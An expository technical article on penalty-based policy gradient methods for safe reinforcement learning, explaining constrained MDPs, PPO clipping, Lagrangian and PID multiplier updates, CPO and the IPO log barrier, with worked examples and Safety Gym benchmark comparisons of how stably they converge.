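# Penalty-based policy gradient methods for safe reinforcement learning, and how stably they converge

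## The constrained problem, the policy gradient and the meanings of stable convergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second requirement. A delivery robot, for example, should reach its destinations quickly and seldom hit anything on the way.

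One way to train a policy for both reward and safety is to subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the training objective. Policy gradient methods improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises the objective fastest, and adding a penalty requires little change to their code. The methods differ in how large the penalty is and how it changes when unsafe events become too frequent or very rare. These choices affect whether training converges.

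### A reward to maximise and a cost to keep under a limit

Most of the field states the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution of starting states and a reward function. They then add a cost function and a cost limit d. A policy π now has two scores, a reward return and a cost return:

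J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_t ]

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, E is the average over the episodes the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later steps count less. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J_R. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the methods work.

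The limit applies to the average cost per episode. With d = 25, a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of five and 0 in the other four is feasible, since its average is 20. Researchers have also studied stricter conditions, such as a cap on the probability of a high-cost episode, but the expected cost is the usual choice.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for setting a limit on unsafe events instead of using the simpler method of deducting a fixed amount of reward for each one and running an ordinary algorithm. First, a designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per episode cannot work out before training which deduction will produce that number. If the deduction is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a deduction that eventually leads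 to a safe policy does not limit how unsafely the agent behaves during training. They also point out that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit expresses this directly, whereas a deduction keeps rewarding lower cost.

A problem with one state, two actions and one-step episodes is enough to compare the penalties. Action A gives reward 1 and cost 1, action B gives reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.25. If p is the probability of A, both the reward return and the cost return equal p. Every policy with p ≤ 0.25 is feasible, and the best of them has p = 0.25. The problem is harder than it looks because this optimum lies exactly on the limit and requires a random choice between the actions.

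### From episodes to a gradient

Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy, usually the weights of a neural network, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. An episode τ has probability P(τ) and total reward R(τ), so J_R = Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ). Because ∇P = P ∇log P,

∇J_R = Σ_τ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ].

The probability of an episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each transition. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. What remains is

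∇J_R = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ].

This estimator is called REINFORCE. The agent can compute it by running episodes and averaging, without knowing how its environment works.

In the two-action example, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that a single parameter θ controls the policy. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for action A and −p for action B. Action A contributes p × (1 − p) × 1 to the policy gradient, and action B contributes nothing because its reward is 0. The policy gradient is therefore p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at p = 0.25. It is positive everywhere, so training without a penalty pushes p towards 1.

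REINFORCE is correct on average but noisy, because it credits every action with the reward of the whole episode. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several quantities that can take the place of R(τ) in the formula. The one with almost the lowest variance is the advantage,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where Q(s,a) is the expected future reward after action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected future reward from s under the policy's usual mix of actions. The advantage is positive for actions that do better than the policy's average and negative for those that do worse. Subtracting V(s) leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because action probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradients of their logarithms therefore average to zero. In the two-action example at p = 0.25, the variance of a one-episode estimate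 falls from about 0.105 to about 0.047 when the advantage replaces the raw reward.

V is not known exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. Schulman and colleagues propose an estimator that takes a weighted average of advantage estimates based on one step of observed rewards, two steps and so on. Using more steps makes an estimate depend less on the critic, which reduces the bias from the critic's errors but increases the variance. Bias is the more serious problem because it can keep an algorithm from converging however much data it has, while more data averages out the noise.

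### Clipping, and a second critic for cost

Data from a simulator is expensive, and it is tempting to take many gradient steps on one batch. The batch comes from the old policy, though, and grows less informative as the new policy moves away. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with this in a method known as PPO. They use the ratio ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which is 1 when the update begins. The average of ρA over the batch is a surrogate objective, an estimate from old data of how the changed policy would perform. PPO maximises a clipped version:

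E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ], with ε typically 0.2.

If an action has a positive advantage, the term grows with the action's probability until ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that the term is flat, so the action contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the term becomes flat once ρ has fallen to 0.8. Because of the minimum, the clip does not limit the loss from changes in the wrong direction, such as when a bad action has become more likely.

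Schulman and colleagues tested variants on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39, mainly because of one task where it did far worse than random behaviour. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. A penalty on the distance between the old and the new policy scored between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on its settings. They explain that such a penalty is difficult to use because it is hard to find a single coefficient that works across different problems, or even throughout one problem, since conditions change as the agent learns. The same difficulty applies to safety penalties.

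The derivation of the policy gradient works equally well with cost in place of reward. It requires a cost critic, a network V_C(s) that predicts the future cost from a given state, and yields a cost advantage A_C(s,a) that is positive for actions more costly than the policy's average. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train this critic by least squares on the discounted costs observed after each state. They also write out a clipped cost term, in which a maximum replaces the minimum:

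E[ max( ρA_C, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_C ) ] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_old) − d).

The maximum makes the cost estimate pessimistic, just as the minimum does for the reward estimate. The last part measures how far the old policy was above or below the limit. Once the probability of a costly action has dropped by a fifth, that action stops contributing to the cost gradient until the next batch. Clipping therefore slows reductions in cost as well as gains in reward, and a policy whose cost is far above the limit usually needs many updates to get back under it.

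Surrogates for reward and cost are exact only at the starting point of an update, where, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, they match both the value and the gradient of the true quantity. Achiam and colleagues bound the cost surrogate's error away from that point by 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average change in action probabilities, times the largest expected cost advantage in any state. For γ = 0.99 the first factor is 19,800. The bound guarantees that small enough steps are safe, but steps that small would be useless in practice, so working algorithms take larger ones and accept some violations.

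### One gradient, many weights

The methods in this family share a common form. They move the policy along

g = ∇J_R(π) − w ∇J_C(π),

the reward gradient minus a weight w times the cost gradient. If the objective contains a penalty φ(J_C − d), the chain rule gives w as the slope of φ at the current cost. The shape of the penalty therefore decides how hard training pushes against cost at each distance from the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use the phrase "effective multiplier" for such a weight when it adds up a learned part and a part that depends on the current violation.

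| Penalty | Weight while cost is under the limit | Weight while cost is over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | constant | the same constant |
| Lagrange multiplier | current value, falling | current value, rising |
| Log barrier | grows without bound near the limit | undefined |
| Exact penalty | zero | constant |
| Quadratic penalty | zero | proportional to the excess |
| Augmented Lagrangian | multiplier only | multiplier plus a part proportional to the excess |

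In the two-action example ∇J_R and ∇J_C both equal p(1 − p), so g = (1 − w) p(1 − p). The gradient pushes p towards 1 if w is below 1 and towards 0 if w is above 1. The policy can stay at p = 0.25 only if w = 1, so the Lagrange multiplier is 1 at the optimum. The multiplier is also the rate at which the optimal reward increases with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would allow 0.01 more reward. But at w = 1 the gradient vanishes for every p, including p = 0.9, so w has to respond to the cost to bring the policy to the limit, even if the right weight is known in advance.

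Larger problems have the same difficulty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two places and can travel between them only through a base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each monitored place and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each move by a coin toss solves the problem, since it splits the time into equal thirds. No fixed weighting of the three rewards makes that policy the only optimal one. If the two monitored places have equal weights that are lower than the base's, the best policy is to return to the base every second step, which leaves half the time for monitoring instead of the required two thirds. If their weights are higher than the base's, the best policy is to stay at one of them permanently. If all three weights are the same, every policy earns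 the same reward.

### Safety Gym and its successor

Most experiments on these methods use one of two simulators. OpenAI released the older one on November 21, 2019, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) presents it as a way to measure how well agents respect safety constraints during training. Ray and colleagues describe its three robots and the three tasks each one faces. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else. The tasks are reaching a series of goal positions, pressing the highlighted button among several, and pushing a box to a target.

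The robot must complete its task while avoiding several kinds of obstacles. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter, vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed barriers, and gremlins are moving objects. In the button task, pressing a wrong button also counts as unsafe. Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which gives 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The simulator generates a new layout for every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

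The cost signal is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, however many obstacles the robot touches. Safety Gym leaves the cost limit to the user. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a feasible policy is unsafe in at most 2.5% of steps on average, and most later work has kept that limit. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. The batches for Point and Car held 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so a training run has about 333 batches and each estimate of the current cost averages 30 episodes.

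The limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted sum of costs, although the theory usually uses discounted sums. At γ = 0.99, a robot that is unsafe 2.5% of the time has a discounted cost of about 2.5, and a discounted limit of 25 would let it be unsafe 25% of the time. Readers comparing limits across papers have to check which sum each one uses.

Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the physics engine MuJoCo that has not been updated or supported since 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite to run on MuJoCo directly. It added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and tasks such as driving in a circle between walls and running under a speed limit. Other environments have several agents, camera input in place of numerical sensors, or a pair of simulated robot hands with restricted finger joints. A companion library, SafePO, contains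 16 algorithms in a common format, and its default cost limit is again 25.

Scores from the new suite and the old one are not directly comparable, even on tasks with the same name, because Ji and colleagues changed the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots, which tended to shake while moving. They also report that the constrained algorithms performed similarly on the new speed-limit tasks, but that performance oscillated strongly on the navigation tasks, where layouts vary a great deal. Steady performance on the speed-limit tasks is therefore weaker evidence of stability than steady performance on the navigation tasks.

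### Four properties under one name

Papers in this field often describe a method as having stable convergence, and the phrase can refer to any of four properties. A method may have one without the others.

Stable convergence can also mean that the cost stays close to the limit during training. The usual evidence is a plot of average episode cost against training steps, because summary numbers can hide large swings around the limit. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps, but acknowledge that a strongly oscillating run can have the same cost rate as a steady one. For example, a policy that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same average as one that stays at 25. The final policy's cost reveals even less about how the cost varied during training, yet *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*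 (2024) observes that many benchmark comparisons use only final return and final cost. Ji and colleagues report how much of training falls into bands that run from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". Belouadah and colleagues measure how often the cost exceeds the limit, how quickly it falls back below it, and how much reward remains after the recovery.

Part of any swing in these measures is sampling noise. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, an average over 30 episodes varies by about 5.5 from batch to batch even when the policy doesn't change. Cost curves also need reward curves beside them, because a flat cost curve may come from a robot that does nothing. On the harder goal task for Doggo, seven of the eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested finished with a cost of exactly 0 and a return below 0.1, while unconstrained PPO reached a return of 42.

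Stable convergence can also mean that repeated runs give similar results. A random seed fixes the initial network and the random draws of a run, so researchers train with several seeds and report the standard deviation of the results. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds and plotted the spread as a band around the average curve. An estimate from so few runs is rough. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it with three seeds, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times it with five. Averaging over seeds can also hide oscillation, because runs that oscillate out of step with one another have a smooth mean.

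Stability may also mean training for a long time without collapse. Neural policies can lose most of their performance after a few bad updates, which Achiam and colleagues give as a reason to limit the size of each step. Collapse can be tested for by training well beyond the usual length and comparing the last policy with the best earlier one. Few benchmark results can reveal late collapse, because training normally stops after a fixed number of steps, such as 10 million. A learned penalty weight adds another risk because it keeps changing throughout training.

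The remaining property, last-iterate convergence, is mathematical and means that the policy itself approaches the solution as training continues. Many theorems prove only the weaker result that the average over all policies met during training is nearly optimal. In the two-action example, a run that plays p = 1 in every fourth round and p = 0 in the other three has an average of exactly 0.25. Neither policy solves the problem, since p = 1 incurs four times the allowed cost and p = 0 earns no reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a result of the weaker kind for a method that keeps updating its multipliers while the agent acts. The agent's behaviour over time satisfies the constraints with probability one and earns nearly the best possible reward, but there is no moment at which one could stop and keep a near-optimal policy. They therefore have the agent keep adjusting the multipliers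 in normal operation after training. Most users want to stop training and deploy a single network, so only a guarantee about the last policy is directly useful to them. Experiments can make such convergence plausible by tracking the distance to a known solution in a small problem, but establishing it takes a proof, and the proof applies to neural policies only if its assumptions hold for them.

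## Fixed and learned penalty weights in the 2019 Safety Gym baselines

### A constant weight on cost

The simplest safety penalty keeps the weight w constant, so that an ordinary policy gradient algorithm can maximise J_R − wJ_C. In the two-action example, no constant weight makes p = 0.25 the only optimum, because the best policy switches from p = 1 to p = 0 as w passes 1. A small error in the weight can therefore produce a policy that always takes the costly action instead of one that never does.

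Simulated robots show similar jumps. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a four-legged ant robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost whenever it left a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant got a high reward but also incurred an enormous cost. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to get any reward.

A weight that suits one task may also fail on another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that robots with high returns needed a large weight to respect the limit, but that the same weight often left robots with low returns far from the best policy. This mismatch can also arise within a single run, because returns grow as the agent learns. A weight that suits a trained agent may outweigh the small rewards an untrained agent finds, so that training settles early on a policy that only avoids cost.

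*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much the useful range of fixed penalty weights varies between tasks. It studies in-context reinforcement learning, in which a trained network improves from one episode to the next by reading its own history, without changing its parameters. The experiment tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded the largest one up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return. That weight was 1 in a small navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 for a car seeking goals and for a running "half-cheetah", and 30 for a point robot seeking goals and for a running ant. This threshold measures only when a penalty starts to destroy reward, not when the agent meets its cost limit. Even so, the point robot's weight of 30 would be far outside the useful range in DarkRoom.

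### A weight that rises with violations

Lagrangian methods learn the weight during training. They start from the function

L(θ, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and look for a policy that maximises it while the Lagrange multiplier λ minimises it. After each batch, the policy takes a gradient step with λ as its penalty weight, and the multiplier follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit, falls while it is under, and never drops below zero. Ray and colleagues added this rule to PPO and to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that restricts how far each update may move the policy. They called the results PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Because the policy and the multiplier update in alternation, such algorithms are also known as primal-dual methods.

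*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO) is an early deep-learning method with a learned penalty weight, called the multiplier. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The policy learns from a discounted mixture of reward and penalty, while the multiplier responds to the original constraint. The convergence proof relies on the difference in speeds because it assumes that the policy has nearly finished adapting to the current multiplier before the multiplier changes.

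Suppose the policy in the two-action example adapts completely in every round, so that it is always the best response to the current multiplier, with p = 1 when λ is below 1 and p = 0 when λ is above 1. Let λ start at 0 and η be 0.12. A round at p = 1 exceeds the limit by 0.75 and raises λ by 0.09. A round at p = 0 is 0.25 under the limit and lowers λ by 0.03. The policy therefore plays p = 1 for the first twelve rounds, until λ reaches 1.08. It then plays p = 0 for three rounds, which lower λ to 0.99, and p = 1 for one round, which returns λ to 1.08, and repeats these four rounds forever.

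The multiplier rule thus produces the run described under last-iterate convergence, in which p averages exactly 0.25 but no single round solves the problem. The multiplier stays close to its correct value of 1. A smaller η would keep it closer, but p would still jump between 0 and 1.

Another problem in the first twelve rounds is that the penalty starts out too weak. If the multiplier starts at 0 and the policy exceeds the limit from the outset, the multiplier equals η times the total excess cost so far. It reaches 1 when the total excess is 1/η, or about 8.3 in this case. Halving the learning rate doubles the amount of unsafe behaviour that has to occur before the penalty is strong enough.

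Achiam and colleagues saw this delay in the ant task. Their primal-dual baseline stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. They also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 for the simpler point robot, which kept the robot safe but could substantially reduce its return. They argue that a high starting value would not help in general. A multiplier that has fallen while the agent still moves poorly will be too low again when the agent discovers a faster and more dangerous way of moving.

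### Why cost and multiplier oscillate

A neural policy moves gradually instead of jumping to the best response, but it can still circle around the solution. Suppose the cost is over the limit. The multiplier rises until the cost has come back down to the limit, so the pressure to reduce cost is strongest at that moment, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier then starts to decrease, and the cost is at its lowest when the multiplier has returned to its value at the solution. Because the cost is still below the limit, the multiplier continues to fall, the reward gradient takes over, and the cost climbs back above the limit.

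Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard multiplier rule is a form of integral control, because it sets the multiplier in proportion to the accumulated error. When an integral controller is badly tuned, its error and output typically oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke and colleagues found the same oscillations in the cost and the multiplier when they trained Doggo on Safety Gym's button task.

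The two-action example allows an exact calculation. Let x be the distance of p from 0.25 and y the distance of λ from 1. The policy gradient is −y p(1 − p), and a small change in θ changes p by another factor of p(1 − p). With a policy learning rate of 1, the equations near the solution are

x′ = −0.035y and y′ = ηx,

where 0.035 is the square of 0.1875. These are the equations of a frictionless pendulum. For η = 0.01, one swing takes about 335 updates, and in the limit of small steps the swings neither shrink nor grow. If η is ten times larger, the swings are about three times faster, and for the same initial error in the multiplier their effect on p is about three times smaller.

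Whether a Lagrangian method settles down by itself depends on the curvature of its objective. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which writes the dynamics as an oscillator with the damping matrix

A = −∇²J_R + λ∇²J_C.

If A is positive definite, the oscillations die out and the method converges. In the two-action example, J_R and J_C are the same function of θ, so at λ = 1 the two terms cancel and no damping remains. A robot's reward and cost rarely cancel exactly, but the damping may still be weak. Stooke and colleagues observed oscillations, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments.

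Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, found that TRPO-Lagrangian oscillated more when its multiplier was updated with Adam rather than plain gradient steps. Adam is a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes and carries momentum from earlier gradients.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the delay by computing a new multiplier at every update. Let s be the proposed change in the policy's parameters, g the reward gradient, b the cost gradient and c = J_C − d the current excess cost. CPO solves

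maximise gᵀs, subject to c + bᵀs ≤ 0 and ½sᵀHs ≤ δ.

The condition c + bᵀs ≤ 0 is the cost limit, with the true cost replaced by a straight-line approximation. The condition on H defines the trust region. It caps the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones, at a small number δ. H is the matrix of second derivatives of that divergence. The solution has the form

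s = (1/κ) H⁻¹(g − νb),

in which κ belongs to the trust region and ν is the multiplier for the cost. CPO calculates both from the current batch and discards them afterwards.

Sometimes the cost is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can satisfy the linear constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as the trust region allows:

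s = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b.

In both cases, a line search shortens the step until the batch estimates satisfy the conditions or come as close as the search allows. For neural networks, H is too large to invert, so CPO approximates its inverse iteratively.

With exact gradients, CPO solves the two-action example. From p = 0.1 with δ = 0.01, successive updates give p = 0.151, 0.209, 0.253 and 0.250. The trust region limits the first two steps, and the linear constraint limits the next two. The third step overshoots because the linear approximation underestimates the cost, which curves upwards as θ increases. Without a trust region, this error would be far worse, and the first step would take p to 0.37.

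Real training adds sampling noise and errors in the cost critic. Achiam and colleagues prove that an update satisfying their conditions, before the linear approximation, leaves the cost at no more than

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 the possible excess is about 443ε, so the theorem leaves room for large violations. They therefore added a safety margin in most of their experiments. A separate network predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and the algorithm counted this probability as extra cost.

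Those experiments used a point mass, an ant and a simple humanoid, with five or ten runs per task. CPO did much better than a primal-dual baseline with the same kind of trust-region step. It brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while the baseline often corrected too much or too little. CPO still nearly met the limit without the safety margin.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ray and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym and obtained the opposite result. They trained PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO, all using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and cautioned that better settings may exist. They also left out the extra cost term that had given CPO its safety margin in 2017.

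To average over environments, they divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO. The normalised violation is

max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of PPO − 25),

so 0 means that the final policy met the limit and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. The cost rate covers the whole of training.

| Algorithm | Violation | Cost rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
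| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.240 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |

Ray and colleagues rank any algorithm that misses the limit below any that meets it, which puts CPO last among the constrained methods despite its high return. The small violations of the Lagrangian methods may be mostly noise. The formula counts a run that ends at a cost of 26 as a violation but does not offset it with one that ends at 24, so a method whose cost fluctuates around the limit gets a violation score slightly above zero. The two Lagrangian methods are harder to rank against each other, because TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward while PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly lower cost rate during training.

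The averages combine very different results for different robots. For Point, the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 0.565 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.348. For Car, both reached about 0.37. For Doggo, they reached only 0.054 and 0.000, although unconstrained algorithms learned to walk and reach goals. The Lagrangian methods therefore kept Doggo's cost down mainly by sacrificing task performance. CPO's constraint violation was about 0.36 for Point and Car but 1.065 for Doggo, slightly worse than with no constraint.

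Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations of the limit to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than those of 2017. They did not isolate the cause in a separate experiment, and the missing safety margin may have contributed. The result is also consistent with a difference in memory between the algorithms. CPO makes a new calculation at each update, so if its estimates are consistently too optimistic, it repeats the same mistake. A Lagrange multiplier carries over from one update to the next and keeps rising for as long as the measured cost exceeds the limit, whatever the reason.

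Gronauer instead attributes CPO's earlier overshoot to constant exploration noise. His Bullet-Safety-Gym combines four robots with four tasks on the PyBullet physics engine. Policies for such robots usually add random noise to their actions to explore. Gronauer reduced this noise steadily to zero during training and tested the final policies without it. CPO, with no safety margin in its cost, met the limit on average in 13 of the 16 environments, as did TRPO-Lagrangian. His explanation is plausible, since random movements near an obstacle cause collisions that a steadier robot would avoid, but his tasks and his test of safety both differ from those of Ray and colleagues.

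TRPO-Lagrangian was still the best constrained method in 10 of Gronauer's 16 environments, because it usually earned more reward. In the circle task with the car, for example, it kept 76% of the unconstrained return, while CPO kept 34%. In a task that rewards fast running, where costs rise sharply within a few updates, a primal-dual method modelled on the 2017 baseline finished with costs 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit for three of the four robots.

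### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues kept the learned multiplier and made it respond to more than the accumulated excess. Their rule has the three terms of a PID controller, a standard device in industry whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. With e = J_C − d as the current excess, each update computes

I ← max(0, I + e)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

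λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D).

The integral term K_I I is the ordinary Lagrange multiplier. It is still needed because only it can keep the penalty weight λ positive once the cost has settled at the limit. The proportional term K_P e raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls below. The derivative term K_D D raises λ while the cost is increasing, even below the limit, and has no effect while the cost is decreasing.

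In the two-action example the proportional term supplies the missing friction. The equation for the distance x from the solution becomes

x″ + 0.035K_P x′ + 0.035ηx = 0.

With η = 0.01 and K_P = 1, the swings shrink by more than 99% in the time one swing used to take. In the general analysis, the term adds a matrix to A that can only increase the damping. A quadratic penalty on the constraint has a similar effect.

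Stooke and colleagues made two further changes, which they also applied to their integral-only baseline. They divided the policy's objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise produce very large steps. They also trained separate critics for reward and cost, which remain valid when λ changes, whereas RCPO's single critic for the mixture immediately becomes out of date.

Their experiments used PPO with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations. On Doggo's button task, with cost limits from 50 to 200, a proportional gain of 1 damped oscillations that persisted with integral control alone. On the harder of Doggo's goal tasks, with a limit of 50, they varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude and averaged four runs per setting. Proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed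 relatively high for K_I below 0.1. PI control (without the derivative term) also reduced the total excess cost during training, their measure of safety, across the same range of K_I in all four environments they examined.

A faster integral term also removes oscillations but lowers reward. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, noise in the cost estimates made the multiplier swing between its extremes, so the policy alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn about the task in every update. Adding derivative control on the button task prevented the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

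Stooke and colleagues claim a new state of the art over the 2019 baselines. This is difficult to check from the scores alone, because their network had a memory and their Doggo experiments used a cost limit at least twice as high. A better-controlled comparison, with their own integral-only baseline, supports the conclusion that the proportional term reduces oscillation.

### How much the settings still matter

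PID control replaces one multiplier setting with three gains. Ji and colleagues warn that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate, too large a derivative gain makes it overreact to noise, and too large an integral gain ties it too closely to past errors. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined effect of all disturbances to the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID rules are special cases of this controller. The controller reduced oscillation in simulation, but its developers have not yet tested it on physical robots.

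The right settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but the correct multiplier becomes ten times larger and every gain needs to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to its own, ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖. When they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on a goal task for Point, the three training runs were almost identical with this correction and differed greatly without it.

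The policy's own learning rate interacts with the multiplier too. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with PPO-Lagrangian while holding the multiplier fixed. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was 1, and 0.0003 worked better when it was 5. A larger multiplier makes the gradient of the penalised objective change more quickly, which calls for smaller steps. They derive two formulas for the policy's learning rate,

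H₁ / (λ + H₂) and H₁′ / (λ + H₂′)²,

whose constants the user chooses. The derivation assumes that the penalised objective is strongly curved around a single optimum. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally false in reinforcement learning, and in the two-action example the objective at λ = 1 is completely flat. Their guarantees concern averages over training.

They tested the formulas with a PID multiplier in four Bullet-Safety-Gym environments, with five runs each and a cost limit of 10. The adaptive rates beat every constant rate in the two circle tasks and roughly matched the best one in the two running tasks. To measure sensitivity in the car's running task, they multiplied H₁, H₁′ and a good constant rate by the same factors, from 0.2 to 4. The table summarises the eight settings for each rule, with the standard deviation of the return across settings as the spread.

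| Policy learning rate | Average return | Spread of return | Average cost | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41 | 9.0 | 5 of 8 |
| H₁ / (λ + H₂) | 529 | 16 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| H₁′ / (λ + H₂′)² | 531 | 15 | 9.9 | 5 of 8 |

The adaptive rates made the return much less sensitive to the choice of constant. Most of the gain came at the smallest settings, where the constant rate made learning too slow and the return reached only 421. The adaptive rates did not make the car more likely to meet its cost limit. The cost also varied widely between runs with identical settings, often by more than half its average.

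Gronauer's results suggest that tuning remains necessary on a larger scale. He tried nine combinations of trust-region size and multiplier learning rate for TRPO-Lagrangian, and none met the limits consistently across his 16 environments. He recommends comparing algorithms over a grid of settings, because a comparison at a single setting can mislead. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also tunes the multiplier for each task, setting both its learning rate and its upper bound to the largest fixed weight that preserved 75% of the return. That weight ranged from 1 to 30, so even the adaptive multiplier needed a sweep of fixed weights in each environment before training could start.

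## Penalties that act before the limit is reached: IPO and its successors

A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero stays there until the policy exceeds its cost limit. A log barrier penalises policies that are still feasible, more heavily the closer their cost is to the limit. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) took this idea from interior-point methods, a classical family of algorithms for constrained optimisation, and applied it to deep reinforcement learning.

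### A penalty on the remaining budget

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) maximises

L_PPO + (1/t) log(d − J_C),

where L_PPO is PPO's clipped objective for reward, d − J_C is the part of the cost budget that the policy leaves unused, and t is a positive number that the user chooses. With several constraints, each gets its own log term. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the unused budget shrinks to zero, and its slope gives the penalty weight

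w = 1 / (t(d − J_C)).

The weight depends only on the current cost. There is no multiplier to learn, and nothing carries over from earlier updates.

In the two-action example, IPO maximises p + (1/t) log(0.25 − p), whose slope is zero at p = 0.25 − 1/t. For t = 20 the solution is p = 0.20, so the policy loses a fifth of the available reward. For t = 4 or less the solution is p = 0, and the agent receives no reward.

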